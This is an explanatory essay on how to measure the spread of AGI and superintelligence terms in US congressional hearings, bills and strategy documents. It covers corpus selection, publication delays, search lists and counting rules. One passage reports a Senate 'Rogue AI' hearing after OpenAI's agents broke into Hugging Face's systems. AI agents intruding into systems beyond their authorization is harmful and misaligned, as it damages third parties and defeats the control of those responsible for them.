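# Measuring the spread of AGI language in congressional hearings and national strategy documents

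## What is being measured, and what the words alone cannot show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. For a long time mainly researchers and technology companies used the term, but officials now use it too. In 2024 four US senators asked congressional committees to define AGI and assess its risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes this request in a collection of similar statements from the US and China. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AGI. "Superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, has also spread to bills, hearings and a presidential order.

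The obvious method, counting the hearings that mention "AGI", can show that the term is spreading but not why. Suppose a search of transcripts finds it in 30 congressional hearings one year and 75 the next (both numbers are invented). Several changes could explain the increase. Committees may have held more hearings on AI and invited more people from AI companies, who use the term every day. Lawmakers may have repeated a word they had just heard, and some may have used AGI as the newest name for an old rivalry with China. Or they may have come to believe something new, for instance that a machine as able as a person is close and that nobody knows how to control it.

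### AGI, superintelligence and timeline claims

Speakers who use the term AGI often mean different things by it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions. OpenAI's is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", which arguably includes physical labour. The International AI Safety Report describes a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system that could do every desk job but no physical work would clearly meet the second definition and might fail the first. Definitions also differ in which humans they use for comparison. A group led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks uses a well-educated adult, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the most competent humans.

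Official texts do not settle the definition either. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), that defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" makes this a loose test. Section 1535 of the annual defence policy law, which Congress enacted that December, uses "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it, as the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) shows. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out the missing definition and described what it took to be the common understanding of AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking. The four senators of 2024 had conceded that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI is or when anyone would have achieved it.

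Definitions of superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) are even scarcer, as Negele and colleagues observe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the word for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term gained a second meaning on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the rule covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a proper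 definition for Congress.

An agency web page about a chatbot that answers questions on parking permits (an invented example) may now count as a federal document on super intelligence. A plot of the term over time will show a steep rise in the autumn of 2026, almost none of it about machines that outthink people. Counting every such hit would be misleading, but so would discarding them all, because some concern decisions about real hazards. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

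A timeline claim is a statement that a named AI milestone will or may arrive by a certain time. It has at least two parts, the milestone and the date, and speakers often add a probability. In a well-known example quoted by Negele and colleagues, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told US senators in September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance that AI research itself would be automated by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Negele and colleagues find it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly sooner. These three claims date different events, so recording them all as forecasts of AGI (for 2026, 2028 and the 2030s)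 would give a false impression of wide disagreement.

### The documents in which the words appear

At a congressional hearing, committee members question invited witnesses, usually in public, to prepare a bill, check on an agency or draw attention to a problem. Written testimony is the statement a witness submits to the committee beforehand. It is often much longer than what the witness says aloud. Kokotajlo, for example, spoke for five minutes and filed a separate full text. A national security strategy is a government's public account of its main security goals, the dangers it sees and the means it intends to use. US law requires the president to send one to Congress. The annual threat assessment is the US intelligence agencies' unclassified summary of the dangers they judge most serious, which the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress.

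Bills, statutes and executive orders also belong to the record. A bill is only a proposal, and any member of Congress can introduce one. A statute is a bill that has become law, and an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The same word carries different weight in different kinds of document. One witness can put "superintelligence" into a hearing transcript by saying it once, whereas a word in a national strategy has normally remained through rounds of drafting and objection by several offices.

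### Threat perception

Threat perception is what decision-makers believe about who or what could harm the state, how badly and how soon. The concept comes from international relations, where the classic treatment is Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Jervis argued that leaders respond to the world as they see it, which depends heavily on what they already believe. They fit new evidence into their existing picture of a rival and readily mistake its defensive steps for aggressive ones. Two governments can therefore perceive different threats in the same facts about AI.

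Scholars in this field commonly split a perceived threat into capability and intent. J. David Singer wrote it as a product in 1958:

*perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent*

Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to multiply them, but the formula shows that if either factor is zero, so is the threat, which is why Britain's nuclear weapons do not alarm Washington. With AGI, timing matters as well, because the capability that officials fear does not exist yet, or exists only in part. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme while the danger still lay ahead. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive weapon in two years has reasons to act now that it would not have if it expected the weapon in thirty.

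A study also has to record the threat referent, the thing feared in a given passage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. Singer's formula fits the first two fairly well but the third badly. People worry about whether the makers of such a system can direct it, and "intent" may be the wrong word for what the system does when they cannot.

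The distinction matters because an official who fears a Chinese AGI has a reason to build faster, while one who fears AGI itself has a reason to slow down or stop, whoever is building it. Both fears appeared in Washington in late September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, where the fear is plainly of the technology. A week later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the senators split over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

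Individual members of Congress divide in the same way. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one language model to collect every member's public statements and another to score them, and listed about 20 members as taking AGI seriously. It describes seven of them as worrying only or mainly about losing a race, usually to China. A tally of "members concerned about AGI" would count these seven together with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to outlaw that race.

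### Four levels: mention, adoption, belief, decision

It helps to separate four things that can be true of a term in the official record:

1. Mention: the term appears.
2. Adoption: an official uses it in his or her own voice.
3. Belief: the use reflects what the official thinks about a threat.
4. Decision: that belief changes what the government does.

Kokotajlo's testimony is a case of mention. He told the subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward superintelligence, and his testimony put the word in the hearing's record whether or not any senator took it up. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's remarks at a House hearing in June 2025 are a case of adoption, because he explained AGI himself, as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention (U.S. Congress, 2025).

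Wasil and Durgin quote Representative Don Beyer as unwilling to ignore the possibility that AI could end humanity even if the odds are one in a thousand, since events with such odds do happen. *What Washington Says About AGI* adds that Beyer, at 75, is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, and in December 2026 he and other members put forward one of the strongest AI bills so far. Several years of consistent and sometimes laborious conduct are much better evidence of what a person believes than a phrase is, though not proof. A search for the term AGI would miss Beyer's one-in-a-thousand remark, one of the clearer statements of belief on record, because the remark doesn't contain the term.

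Section 1535 is the natural candidate for decision. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026, headed by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must meet at least every three months, and its tasks include analysing which technologies could enable AGI and assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it. A report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

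None of these levels follows from the one before. A mention may come from someone who holds no public office. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. A rise in the term's frequency across such hearings might mostly reflect who was invited. Since the order of September 2026, the inference from one level to the next fails even for officials' own texts, because a civil servant who writes "super intelligence" is now following an instruction.

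It is harder to check whether officials who adopt a phrase also believe it, because they can have more than one reason to use it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) shows politicians invoking the race with China for several purposes. Representative Brett Guthrie did so while a committee was considering a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for refineries of critical minerals. Another member, Barr, used the race to call for more coal, and Democrats have used it to attack the Trump administration. Guthrie is also one of the roughly 20 members whom *What Washington Says About AGI* lists as taking AGI seriously. He may well do so, but someone who wanted the refineries for other reasons, and had noticed which argument was winning that year, could have given the same speech. More statements of the same kind would not show which explanation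 is right.

Belief, in turn, may not change any decision. A reader of *What Washington Says About AGI* who works in policy warned in a comment that a politician can profess concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using each bill's flaws as an excuse. Even a sincere believer may lack the votes. Nor does the existence of section 1535 reveal what its supporters feared, because legislators create committees for many reasons, including to please a colleague or to put off a harder choice. A decision can also be described without the term AGI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) does when it explains the steering committee's job.

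### Why belief is the thing to establish

Much of the argument about AGI and international security assumes that officials believe AGI is a real prospect. One argument is that if leaders in Washington and Beijing both expect a system soon that neither could control, they share a danger and so have a reason to agree on limits. Wasil and Durgin offer some support for this. They found experts in both countries voicing concern about AI that escapes human control, and joint statements calling for red lines. However, they collected only public statements and did not aim to be systematic.

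The other line of argument leads to worst-case planning. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which fears a rival's imminent lead may prefer sabotage, or even an attack on data centres, to living at that rival's mercy. Negele and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that the outcome depends partly on how large an advantage leaders think AGI would confer and on how they read each other's intentions. They also note that preventive war has been rare and that risk aversion may hold leaders back.

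Short timelines make both arguments stronger, but neither holds if officials have only picked up the vocabulary. For example, a lawmaker who says "AGI" to get a power plant approved has no new reason to sign a treaty or risk a war.

Borrowed words can still do damage because foreign governments read them. Officials in Beijing cannot see what an American committee chairman privately thinks, and Jervis's work suggests that they will interpret his speeches in light of what they already suspect. Negele and colleagues report that critics worry talk of an AGI race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, Chinese analysts who mistook American slogans for plans could help start such a race.

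## Choosing the documents and knowing who wrote them

To count mentions of AGI in Congress, researchers must first choose a corpus, the set of documents to search. This choice determines much of the result, because the count will miss any hearing the corpus leaves out. A mention attributed to a member may have come from that member, an aide, a transcriber or a language model.

### One hearing, several texts

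Written testimony is published first. House rules require committees to post a witness's statement online 24 hours before the witness appears where practicable, and at most a day afterwards (Hudiburg 2025, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*). Many Senate committees also post testimony shortly after a hearing (U.S. Senate, *How to . . . find committee hearings*). A corpus of these statements is quick to build, but it contains only the vocabulary of witnesses and their employers.

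A preliminary transcript sometimes follows on congress.gov. The one for *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party hearing at which Krishnamoorthi explained AGI, still has a court-reporting firm's name at the top and a number on every line. In his explanation, line number 125 falls between "artificial general" and "intelligence", so a simple search for the full phrase would miss the sentence. Where a witness's written statement should appear, the transcript has only a note that it follows.

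The official print is published last, on GovInfo, the Government Publishing Office's website. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* explains that speakers may correct only technical, grammatical and typing errors, so a member cannot remove a remark about superintelligence or add a new one. Small edits still affect a word count. In the print of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), a hearing on the future of AI, one witness speaks of "Large Language models (LLM)s", which nobody says aloud. Someone seems to have added abbreviations after the spelled-out terms. The same witness's "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" may therefore be a single utterance that a search for both the full term and the abbreviation would count twice.

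At that hearing the chairwoman, Nancy Mace, told witnesses that their written statements would appear in full in the hearing record, but the print only refers readers to the House's online document repository. It also lists questions for the record, the written questions that members send to witnesses after a hearing, among documents that "may be available upon request". The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* notes that committee staff may draft such questions, so even a researcher who obtains them cannot be sure who wrote them.

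Some hearings are closed to the public. A House committee can vote to close a hearing if the testimony would endanger national security. Most committees can then close one more day of hearings, but Armed Services, Intelligence, Appropriations and Homeland Security can close up to five more in a row. These four committees are the most likely to hear secret intelligence about a Chinese AGI programme. Private briefings normally leave no public transcript either. If AGI never comes up in these committees' public records, that is only weak evidence that their members aren't thinking about it.

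### The floor, bills and committee reports

The Congressional Record covers debate in the two chambers. According to the "Congressional Record" chapter of *House Practice*, the House's procedural manual, it must be a "substantially verbatim" account, and members may correct only slips. With permission, however, they may also "revise and extend" what they said, and the additions appear in a different typeface. A separate part, Extensions of Remarks, contains undelivered speeches, articles and other material. Plain-text downloads don't preserve typefaces, so researchers who rely on them can mistake insertions for speech. The permanent edition also moves extensions about a bill directly after the debate on it, so a corpus that mixes the daily and permanent editions may contain the same text twice.

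A bill's sponsor is responsible for its text, but aides and the lawyers in Congress's drafting offices usually write it. Once a member introduces a bill, that version stays fixed and any changes appear in new versions, so a study that includes every version will count the same sentence about AGI several times.

Committee reports, which committee staff mostly write, explain a bill and give the committee's reasons for supporting it. Most bills die in committee, so they never get a report. Researchers have to collect the reports separately because the House printing rules in the 1995–1996 edition of *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* excluded already printed reports from the Congressional Record. Bills and reports usually reach congress.gov within days or weeks.

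### Why the latest months look quiet

Printed hearings take far longer to appear. GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings* puts the usual delay at two months to two years, and some committees' hearings never reach the site. ProQuest's *Committee Hearings*, a commercial publisher's guide, gives a delay of six months to a year for most hearings.

The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect on a study run on 1 December 2026. Committees hold 100 hearings every month, and AGI comes up in a tenth of them, so the true rate stays constant.

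| Month of hearing | Hearings held | In print by 1 December | Prints that mention AGI | Share of prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 100 | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| June 2026 | 100 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| November 2026 | 100 | 0 | 0 | unknown |

A chart of raw hits would fall from nine to zero, and a reader might conclude that Congress had lost interest in AGI. Dividing by the number of prints gives the right answer here, but only because these imaginary committees all publish at the same speed, which real committees don't. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022, when video took priority during the pandemic, and only a few for 2023. If the slow committees also talk most about AGI, the share will be too low as well.

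GovInfo records both the date of a hearing and the date of publication, so a researcher can work out each committee's usual delay and end the series before the months in which many transcripts are still unpublished. House committee chairs must announce hearings in the Daily Digest, a section of the Congressional Record, normally a week ahead. After removing cancelled hearings, a researcher can use those notices to list the House hearings the corpus should contain. Preliminary transcripts can fill some gaps, but researchers who switch to them for recent months should report it, because the change of source can itself change the count.

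### All hearings, or only hearings about AI

A study of spread needs to include hearings without "artificial intelligence" in the title, because a term spreads by turning up where nobody expected it. Leach used only hearings about AI, a Senate series of six called "Oversight of AI" with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. That suited a study of how the participants in those hearings understood AI.

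In the invented example from earlier, 30 hearings mention AGI in one year and 75 in the next. Suppose that Congress held 1,200 hearings each year, close to the yearly average in Hiray and colleagues' collection, and that 40 of them had AI in the title, of which 20 mentioned AGI. A researcher who counted only the hearings with AI in the title would get 50% in both years and conclude that nothing had changed. Counting all hearings would show a rise from 2.5% to 6.25%, all of it in hearings on matters such as weapons, intelligence and budgets.

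The labelled set also makes attention to AI in general look constant. Every hearing in it is about AI, so the share that discusses AI is 100% every year. Only the number of such hearings can change, and that depends partly on how committees title their hearings.

Choosing legislation by its label can miss many relevant documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counted 147 AI-related documents in laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and 111 of them came from the annual defence authorization acts. A later act in that series included section 1535 and its AGI committee.

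Searching everything takes more work. A year of hearings comes to some 40 million words, based on the average of about 33,000 words per transcript that Hiray and colleagues give. A computer can search that easily, and people then need to read only the passages it finds.

### Ready-made collections

Hiray and colleagues' dataset, CoCoHD, saves much of this work. It covers 32,697 hearings, with transcripts for nearly all of them, and standardizes committee names that GovInfo spells in several ways. It ends in January 2024, so it can provide little more than a baseline for the period before talk of AGI became common in Washington.

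Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, split 16,130 hearings into separate utterances by speaker, using transcripts available in April 2022. When they checked 5,000 utterances by hand, 302 were wrong, and in 226 of those the software had run separate utterances together. The error rate was 6% overall and 15% in the most recent Congress they covered. An error rate of 6% would be acceptable for most purposes, but here a merged utterance can credit a witness's "AGI" to a member of Congress, so that a mention is counted as an adoption.

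AGORA, the archive that holds the text of section 1535, contains laws, bills, regulations and similar documents, but no hearings or speeches. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, it is meant to include every federal law, bill and regulation since 2020 that directly and substantively addresses AI, with a lag of a few months. It also includes executive orders, but its coverage of US states and other countries is patchy. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which analysed about 1,000 AGORA documents, cautions that most are US federal proposals and that any patterns reflect this. The archive keeps growing, so a study should name the release it searched, for example version 1.30.0 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026). Otherwise, readers could mistake newly added documents for newly written ones.

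AGORA also splits large acts into sections, so counting documents and counting laws will give quite different trends.

Its selection rule matters more for AGI. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that a single screener decides whether a document belongs. Screeners leave out texts that mention AI only in passing or in "findings of Congress", the part of a bill where sponsors set out the facts and concerns behind it. The archive would probably omit, for example, an imagined bill to speed up power-plant permits whose findings warn that China is close to AGI. Bills like this are where researchers would look for lawmakers using the term to win an argument about something else.

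The same problem affects conclusions about what worries Congress. The second part of *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* reports that fewer enactments address risks or harms than propose steps such as government support, and suggests that Congress may care more about harnessing AI than about its dangers. That may be right, but some of the gap may arise because AGORA's annotators tag only operative text, the provisions with practical effect. They don't tag the findings, where sponsors usually describe the danger.

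### Text that aides and language models draft

Members of Congress have long delivered statements that their aides wrote. Krishnamoorthi's opening statement on AGI came with posters and a clip from *The Matrix*, so his office had clearly prepared it. A member who delivers such a statement takes responsibility for it, which makes it good evidence of adoption. It is weaker evidence of belief, since an aide may have chosen "AGI" over "advanced AI".

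Language models now draft some of the text too. Nicholas Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (2026) ran the Congressional Record and all bills of the 118th and 119th Congresses (January 2023 onward) through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 25% of the documents in the Record from the latest three months. About 3% of floor speeches and 26% of extensions of remarks were largely AI-written. Many extensions are congratulations or commendations, so a lot of the AI-written text is probably unrelated to AI policy.

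The figure for extensions is more reliable than the one for speeches. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of human-written texts (a hypothetical rate), about two-thirds of the flagged floor speeches would be false alarms, but only about 6% of the flagged extensions would be. Decker vouches for Pangram's accuracy, but the company gave Decker much of the detection for free, and one reader doubted that any detector could avoid false positives altogether.

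A rival detector gives a much higher figure for speeches. *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (Gillham, 2026) classed 8.4% of floor remarks longer than 100 words as likely AI in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026 up to mid-August. Gillham runs the company that sells the detector. The two studies use different cut-offs and cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap, but a study of AGI language shouldn't rely on either figure for speeches. A useful check would be to run each detector on speeches from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when nearly every flag would be an error.

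Decker also withdrew his finding that aides carried their AI habits from office to office, after he found a mistake in his statistics and the corrected analysis showed no such effect. His introduction still includes the original claim, so a hurried reader could mistake it for a current finding.

The main worry for a study of vocabulary is that texts from different offices may no longer be independent. If 50 members start to mention superintelligence in the same month, the wording could come from one popular model rather than 50 separate judgements. Decker found that AI-written speeches were wordier and less specific, and also more socially progressive than others from the same party. He attributes the political difference largely to the models' style and to which texts offices use them for. A model's style could also affect whether a text uses "AGI", though neither Decker nor Gillham tested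 for that.

Live exchanges are better evidence, especially when a member reacts to an answer that nobody could have scripted. They still have to be interpreted carefully, because questions at hearings are often accusations or performances, as Rudra and colleagues point out.

### A checklist for judging someone else's corpus

- Could you rebuild the list of documents from the description, including the date of collection and the release of any ready-made dataset?
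- Does it cover all hearings or only those with AI in the title? If only the latter, disregard any claim about spread.
- For each month and committee, how many of the hearings that took place does it contain? Distrust a fall in the most recent year until you know.
- Does it date hearings by the day they took place or by the day of publication?
- Does it separate members from witnesses and speech from insertions, and did a person check a sample?
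- Has anyone removed repeated versions of bills and duplicate copies of transcripts?
- What did the screeners leave out, and is that where borrowed language would be?
- If the study draws conclusions about belief, how much of its evidence is text that the member probably composed?

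## Finding the terms and counting them

Two researchers who search the same corpus can report very different amounts of AGI talk if one searches for three terms and the other for eight, or if one counts every use of "AGI" and the other counts the hearings that contain it. A total is hard to interpret unless the study also publishes its search terms and counting rule.

### Building the search list

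The list starts with "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI", then adds the terms speakers use for the same idea or a closely related one. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that people often conflate AGI with "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "strong AI". A workable list for Congress has eight entries.

| Term | Also match | Typical false hits |
|---|---|---|
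| artificial general intelligence | the phrase split by a line break or line number | names of bills and organisations |
| AGI | capitals only | adjusted gross income |
| superintelligence | "superintelligent" | company names |
| super intelligence | "super-intelligence" | ordinary AI, in agency texts since 29 September 2026 |
| ASI | capitals only | the Italian Space Agency |
| human-level AI | "human-level artificial intelligence" | claims about a single task |
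| transformative AI | "transformative artificial intelligence" | praise for any useful product |
| singularity | none | black holes |

The software should match whole words. A search for the letters "agi" will also find "imagine" and "fragile", and a search for "asi" will find "basic" and "Asia". At the House Oversight subcommittee's hearing of 17 September 2025, one witness called for an "agile talent pipeline", which a search for "agi" would wrongly count.

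Then somebody has to read a few transcripts from start to finish to learn what the list misses. At the same hearing, Representative Eric Burlison quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the "ultraintelligent machine", which could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. This is one of the oldest statements of the idea behind superintelligence, and none of the eight terms matches it. Adding "ultraintelligent" to the list would add few false matches, since the word hardly occurs elsewhere.

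Other additions would bring in more false matches. A witness at the hearing, Samuel Hammond, imagined a world where "we build the AGI, we build the general intelligence" but China gets the factories. The list catches this remark only because he also said "AGI". Adding "general intelligence" without "artificial" would catch speakers who used only that phrase, but it would also match Egypt's General Intelligence Service and Jordan's General Intelligence Directorate, which can come up when a committee discusses the Middle East. One compromise is to count the phrase only when "AI" occurs within a sentence or two of it.

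Once the list is settled, researchers have to apply the same version to every year. Adding a word because it is popular in 2026, without checking what speakers said instead in 2023, creates a false rise in the data. It also helps to report AGI, superintelligence and the looser terms separately. If speakers merely switch from "singularity" to "AGI", the AGI count rises while the combined total stays flat, so readers need both.

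### Dealing with false hits

Tax lawyers and members of Congress also use "AGI" to mean adjusted gross income, a taxpayer's income after certain deductions, which many US tax credits depend on. This use surges whenever Congress rewrites the tax code, as it did in 2025, when talk of artificial general intelligence was also spreading. An unfiltered chart of the abbreviation for that year would mix the two meanings.

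A simple filter discards any "AGI" with "income", "deduction" or "taxpayer" nearby, but it will make mistakes. For example, if a member warned that AGI would put so many people out of work that income tax revenue would collapse, the filter would discard that mention. A person should therefore read samples of both the discarded and the remaining mentions.

Company names are easier to handle. The word "superintelligence" appears in a transcript whenever a chair introduces an employee of Safe Superintelligence or Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a short list of exclusions removes these matches.

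Terms that appear in bill titles can be tagged as a separate category, so that analysts can either count them or leave them out. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi saying at a June 2025 hearing that he was working on an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. His sentence contains two hits, one in the title and one in his own explanation. A clerk who later reads the title aloud hasn't adopted the term, but a sponsor usually has some say in a bill's name, so deleting every title would lose evidence about sponsors.

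### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of search hits that really concern the thing sought. Recall is the share of all relevant passages that the search finds. With both, a researcher can estimate how many relevant passages the corpus contains:

*relevant passages = hits × precision ÷ recall*

A search might return 400 hits with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.60 (these numbers are invented). Then 400 × 0.30 = 120 of the hits are relevant. Those 120 are 60% of all the relevant passages, so the corpus contains about 120 ÷ 0.60 = 200. The raw count is double the true figure, even though the search missed 80 relevant passages.

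Precision is easy to estimate by reading a random sample of hits. Recall is harder because the missed passages aren't in the results. One way to estimate it is to sample passages that mention AI but that the search did not flag. If there are 10,000 of these, and a reader finds 4 relevant ones in a sample of 500, then about 80 of the 10,000 are relevant. Adding the 120 relevant passages that the search found gives a total of 200, so recall is about 120 ÷ 200, or 0.60. This estimate is shaky because a reader could easily find 4 by chance even if such samples contained 1 or 10 on average, and that range puts the total anywhere from about 140 to 325. The estimate also leaves out relevant passages that never mention AI, such as Burlison's quotation.

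The greater danger for a study of spread is that recall changes over time. Suppose the corpus has 200 relevant passages in each of two years. In the first year speakers use varied expressions ("machines smarter than us", "the Terminator scenario") and the search finds 60% of the passages. By the second year most speakers have settled on "AGI" and it finds 90%. Relevant hits rise 50%, from 120 to 180, although nobody is discussing the subject more than before. The raw count may hide this increase. If the 280 false hits from tax debates stay constant, the raw count rises only from 400 to 460, and the 50% rise appears after someone removes the false hits.

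That is a real change in vocabulary, and a study of vocabulary should report it, but it would be wrong to report it as growing concern. Estimating recall separately for each period and dividing each period's count by its own recall corrects for the change: 120 ÷ 0.6 and 180 ÷ 0.9 both give 200.

Recall can also differ between groups of speakers, and a single published score is little help in detecting this. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) argues that reporting precision and recall gives little protection against biased conclusions. It recommends using hand-labelled data to test whether the errors are systematic, then correcting for them statistically. It also advises trying manual analysis first, to see whether hand-labelled data would be enough on its own. Manual analysis may well be practical for AGI in Congress, since there are only hundreds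 or low thousands of relevant passages.

### One hearing counted by hand

The hearing of 17 September 2025, "Shaping Tomorrow", is short enough for the terms to be counted by eye. It ran from 2:02 to 3:20 p.m. Six members attended, including the chairwoman, Nancy Mace. The three witnesses were Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. The writer made the tally below by reading the official print by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

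| Term | Chair | Other members | Witnesses | Inserted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, in full or abbreviated | 1 | 0 | 6 | unknown |
| superintelligence | 0 | 1 | 1 | unknown |
| superintelligent | 0 | 0 | 3 | unknown |
| singularity | 4 | 2 | 3 | unknown |
| human-level AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | unknown |
| transformative AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | unknown |
| super intelligence, ASI | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
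| Total | 5 | 3 | 15 | unknown |

The last column is marked "unknown" because the print lists the inserted documents without reproducing them. One is an article Burlison submitted about AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent. The witnesses' written statements are missing too, though Brookings has published the one by Turner Lee (2025). If added, it would need its own column, because witnesses' oral remarks often repeat their written statements. Entering zeros for the missing documents would imply, without evidence, that the terms don't appear in them.

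Witnesses made six of the seven mentions of AGI. Hammond and Turner Lee made three each, although two of Hammond's, the full term and its bracketed abbreviation, are probably one utterance. Lawmakers, by contrast, made six of the nine mentions of "singularity". Mace asked Hammond to define the word and to say how soon the singularity would arrive, and John McGuire then asked the other witnesses about the timing. A search for "AGI" alone would have found only one of the lawmakers' eight hits, against six of the witnesses' 15.

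Burlison has no hits, even with the full list of eight terms. Yet he called the subject one of his favourites, read out Good's prediction and asked about AI systems that improve themselves. *What Washington Says About AGI* includes him among the members of Congress who take AGI seriously. At this hearing, at least, his count is zero because the search list doesn't include the words he used to discuss the subject.

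The table also doesn't show how the speakers used the words, which requires separate coding. In one of her mentions, Turner Lee said she was "far more skeptical of AGI", and in her only mention, Mace was reporting what some experts were warning about.

### What to count

The seven mentions of AGI at this hearing become a different number under each counting rule.

| Unit | AGI at this hearing | Main weakness |
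|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 7 | one speaker can inflate it |
| Speaking turns | 5 | interruptions create extra turns |
| Distinct speakers | 3, including 1 member | a passing remark counts as much as a long campaign |
| Documents | 1 | one mention counts as much as a hundred |
| Rate | about 500 per million words | it swings wildly in short texts |

The most useful measures of spread are usually the share of hearings in which anyone says the term and the number of distinct members who say it. Both rise when the term reaches new places, but not when one enthusiast repeats it. However, the share of hearings treats short and long hearings alike, a problem that *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) describes for text collections in general. A five-hour hearing has more chances to include "AGI" than a one-hour hearing, so the share can rise just because hearings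 get longer.

A rate per million words adjusts for length, but it can mislead when the text is short. This hearing's seven mentions come to about 500 per million, which suggests heavy use of AGI language. The same seven mentions would add less than 0.2 per million to the rate for a year of hearings, which runs to some 40 million words. The word count also depends on how software divides text into words. Hiray and colleagues left their collection of hearings as raw text because different tasks call for different divisions. A study has to use the same method of dividing text for every year.

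Speeches are the natural unit for counting terms in floor debate, but researchers first have to decide what qualifies as a speech. *Politics of Feelings* (2026), a study of emotion in the Congressional Record from 1973 to 2024, removed duplicates, anything under ten words, and purely procedural remarks, which it identified with a language model. The remaining 1,766,113 speeches are a sensible denominator for floor debate. The ten-word rule would work badly for hearings, where members often ask short questions, such as Mace's five-word "Is China our greatest threat?"

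In hearings, the question-and-answer exchange is a better unit, and Rudra and colleagues built their dataset around it. The September hearing is too recent to be in that dataset, but it offers an example. Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked the three witnesses whether AI would create more jobs than it displaced, and Turner Lee brought up AGI in her answer. The exchange would count as mentioning AGI, and recording the question separately from the answers would show that Subramanyam did not raise it.

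Counts of distinct speakers also need a denominator. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists roughly 20 members of Congress, or about 4% of the 535. The search behind that list found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, and excluding them raises the share to about 5%. The difference is small here, but the choice of denominator would matter much more in a comparison over time, because members who had said nothing about AI in 2023 may have been asked about it constantly since.

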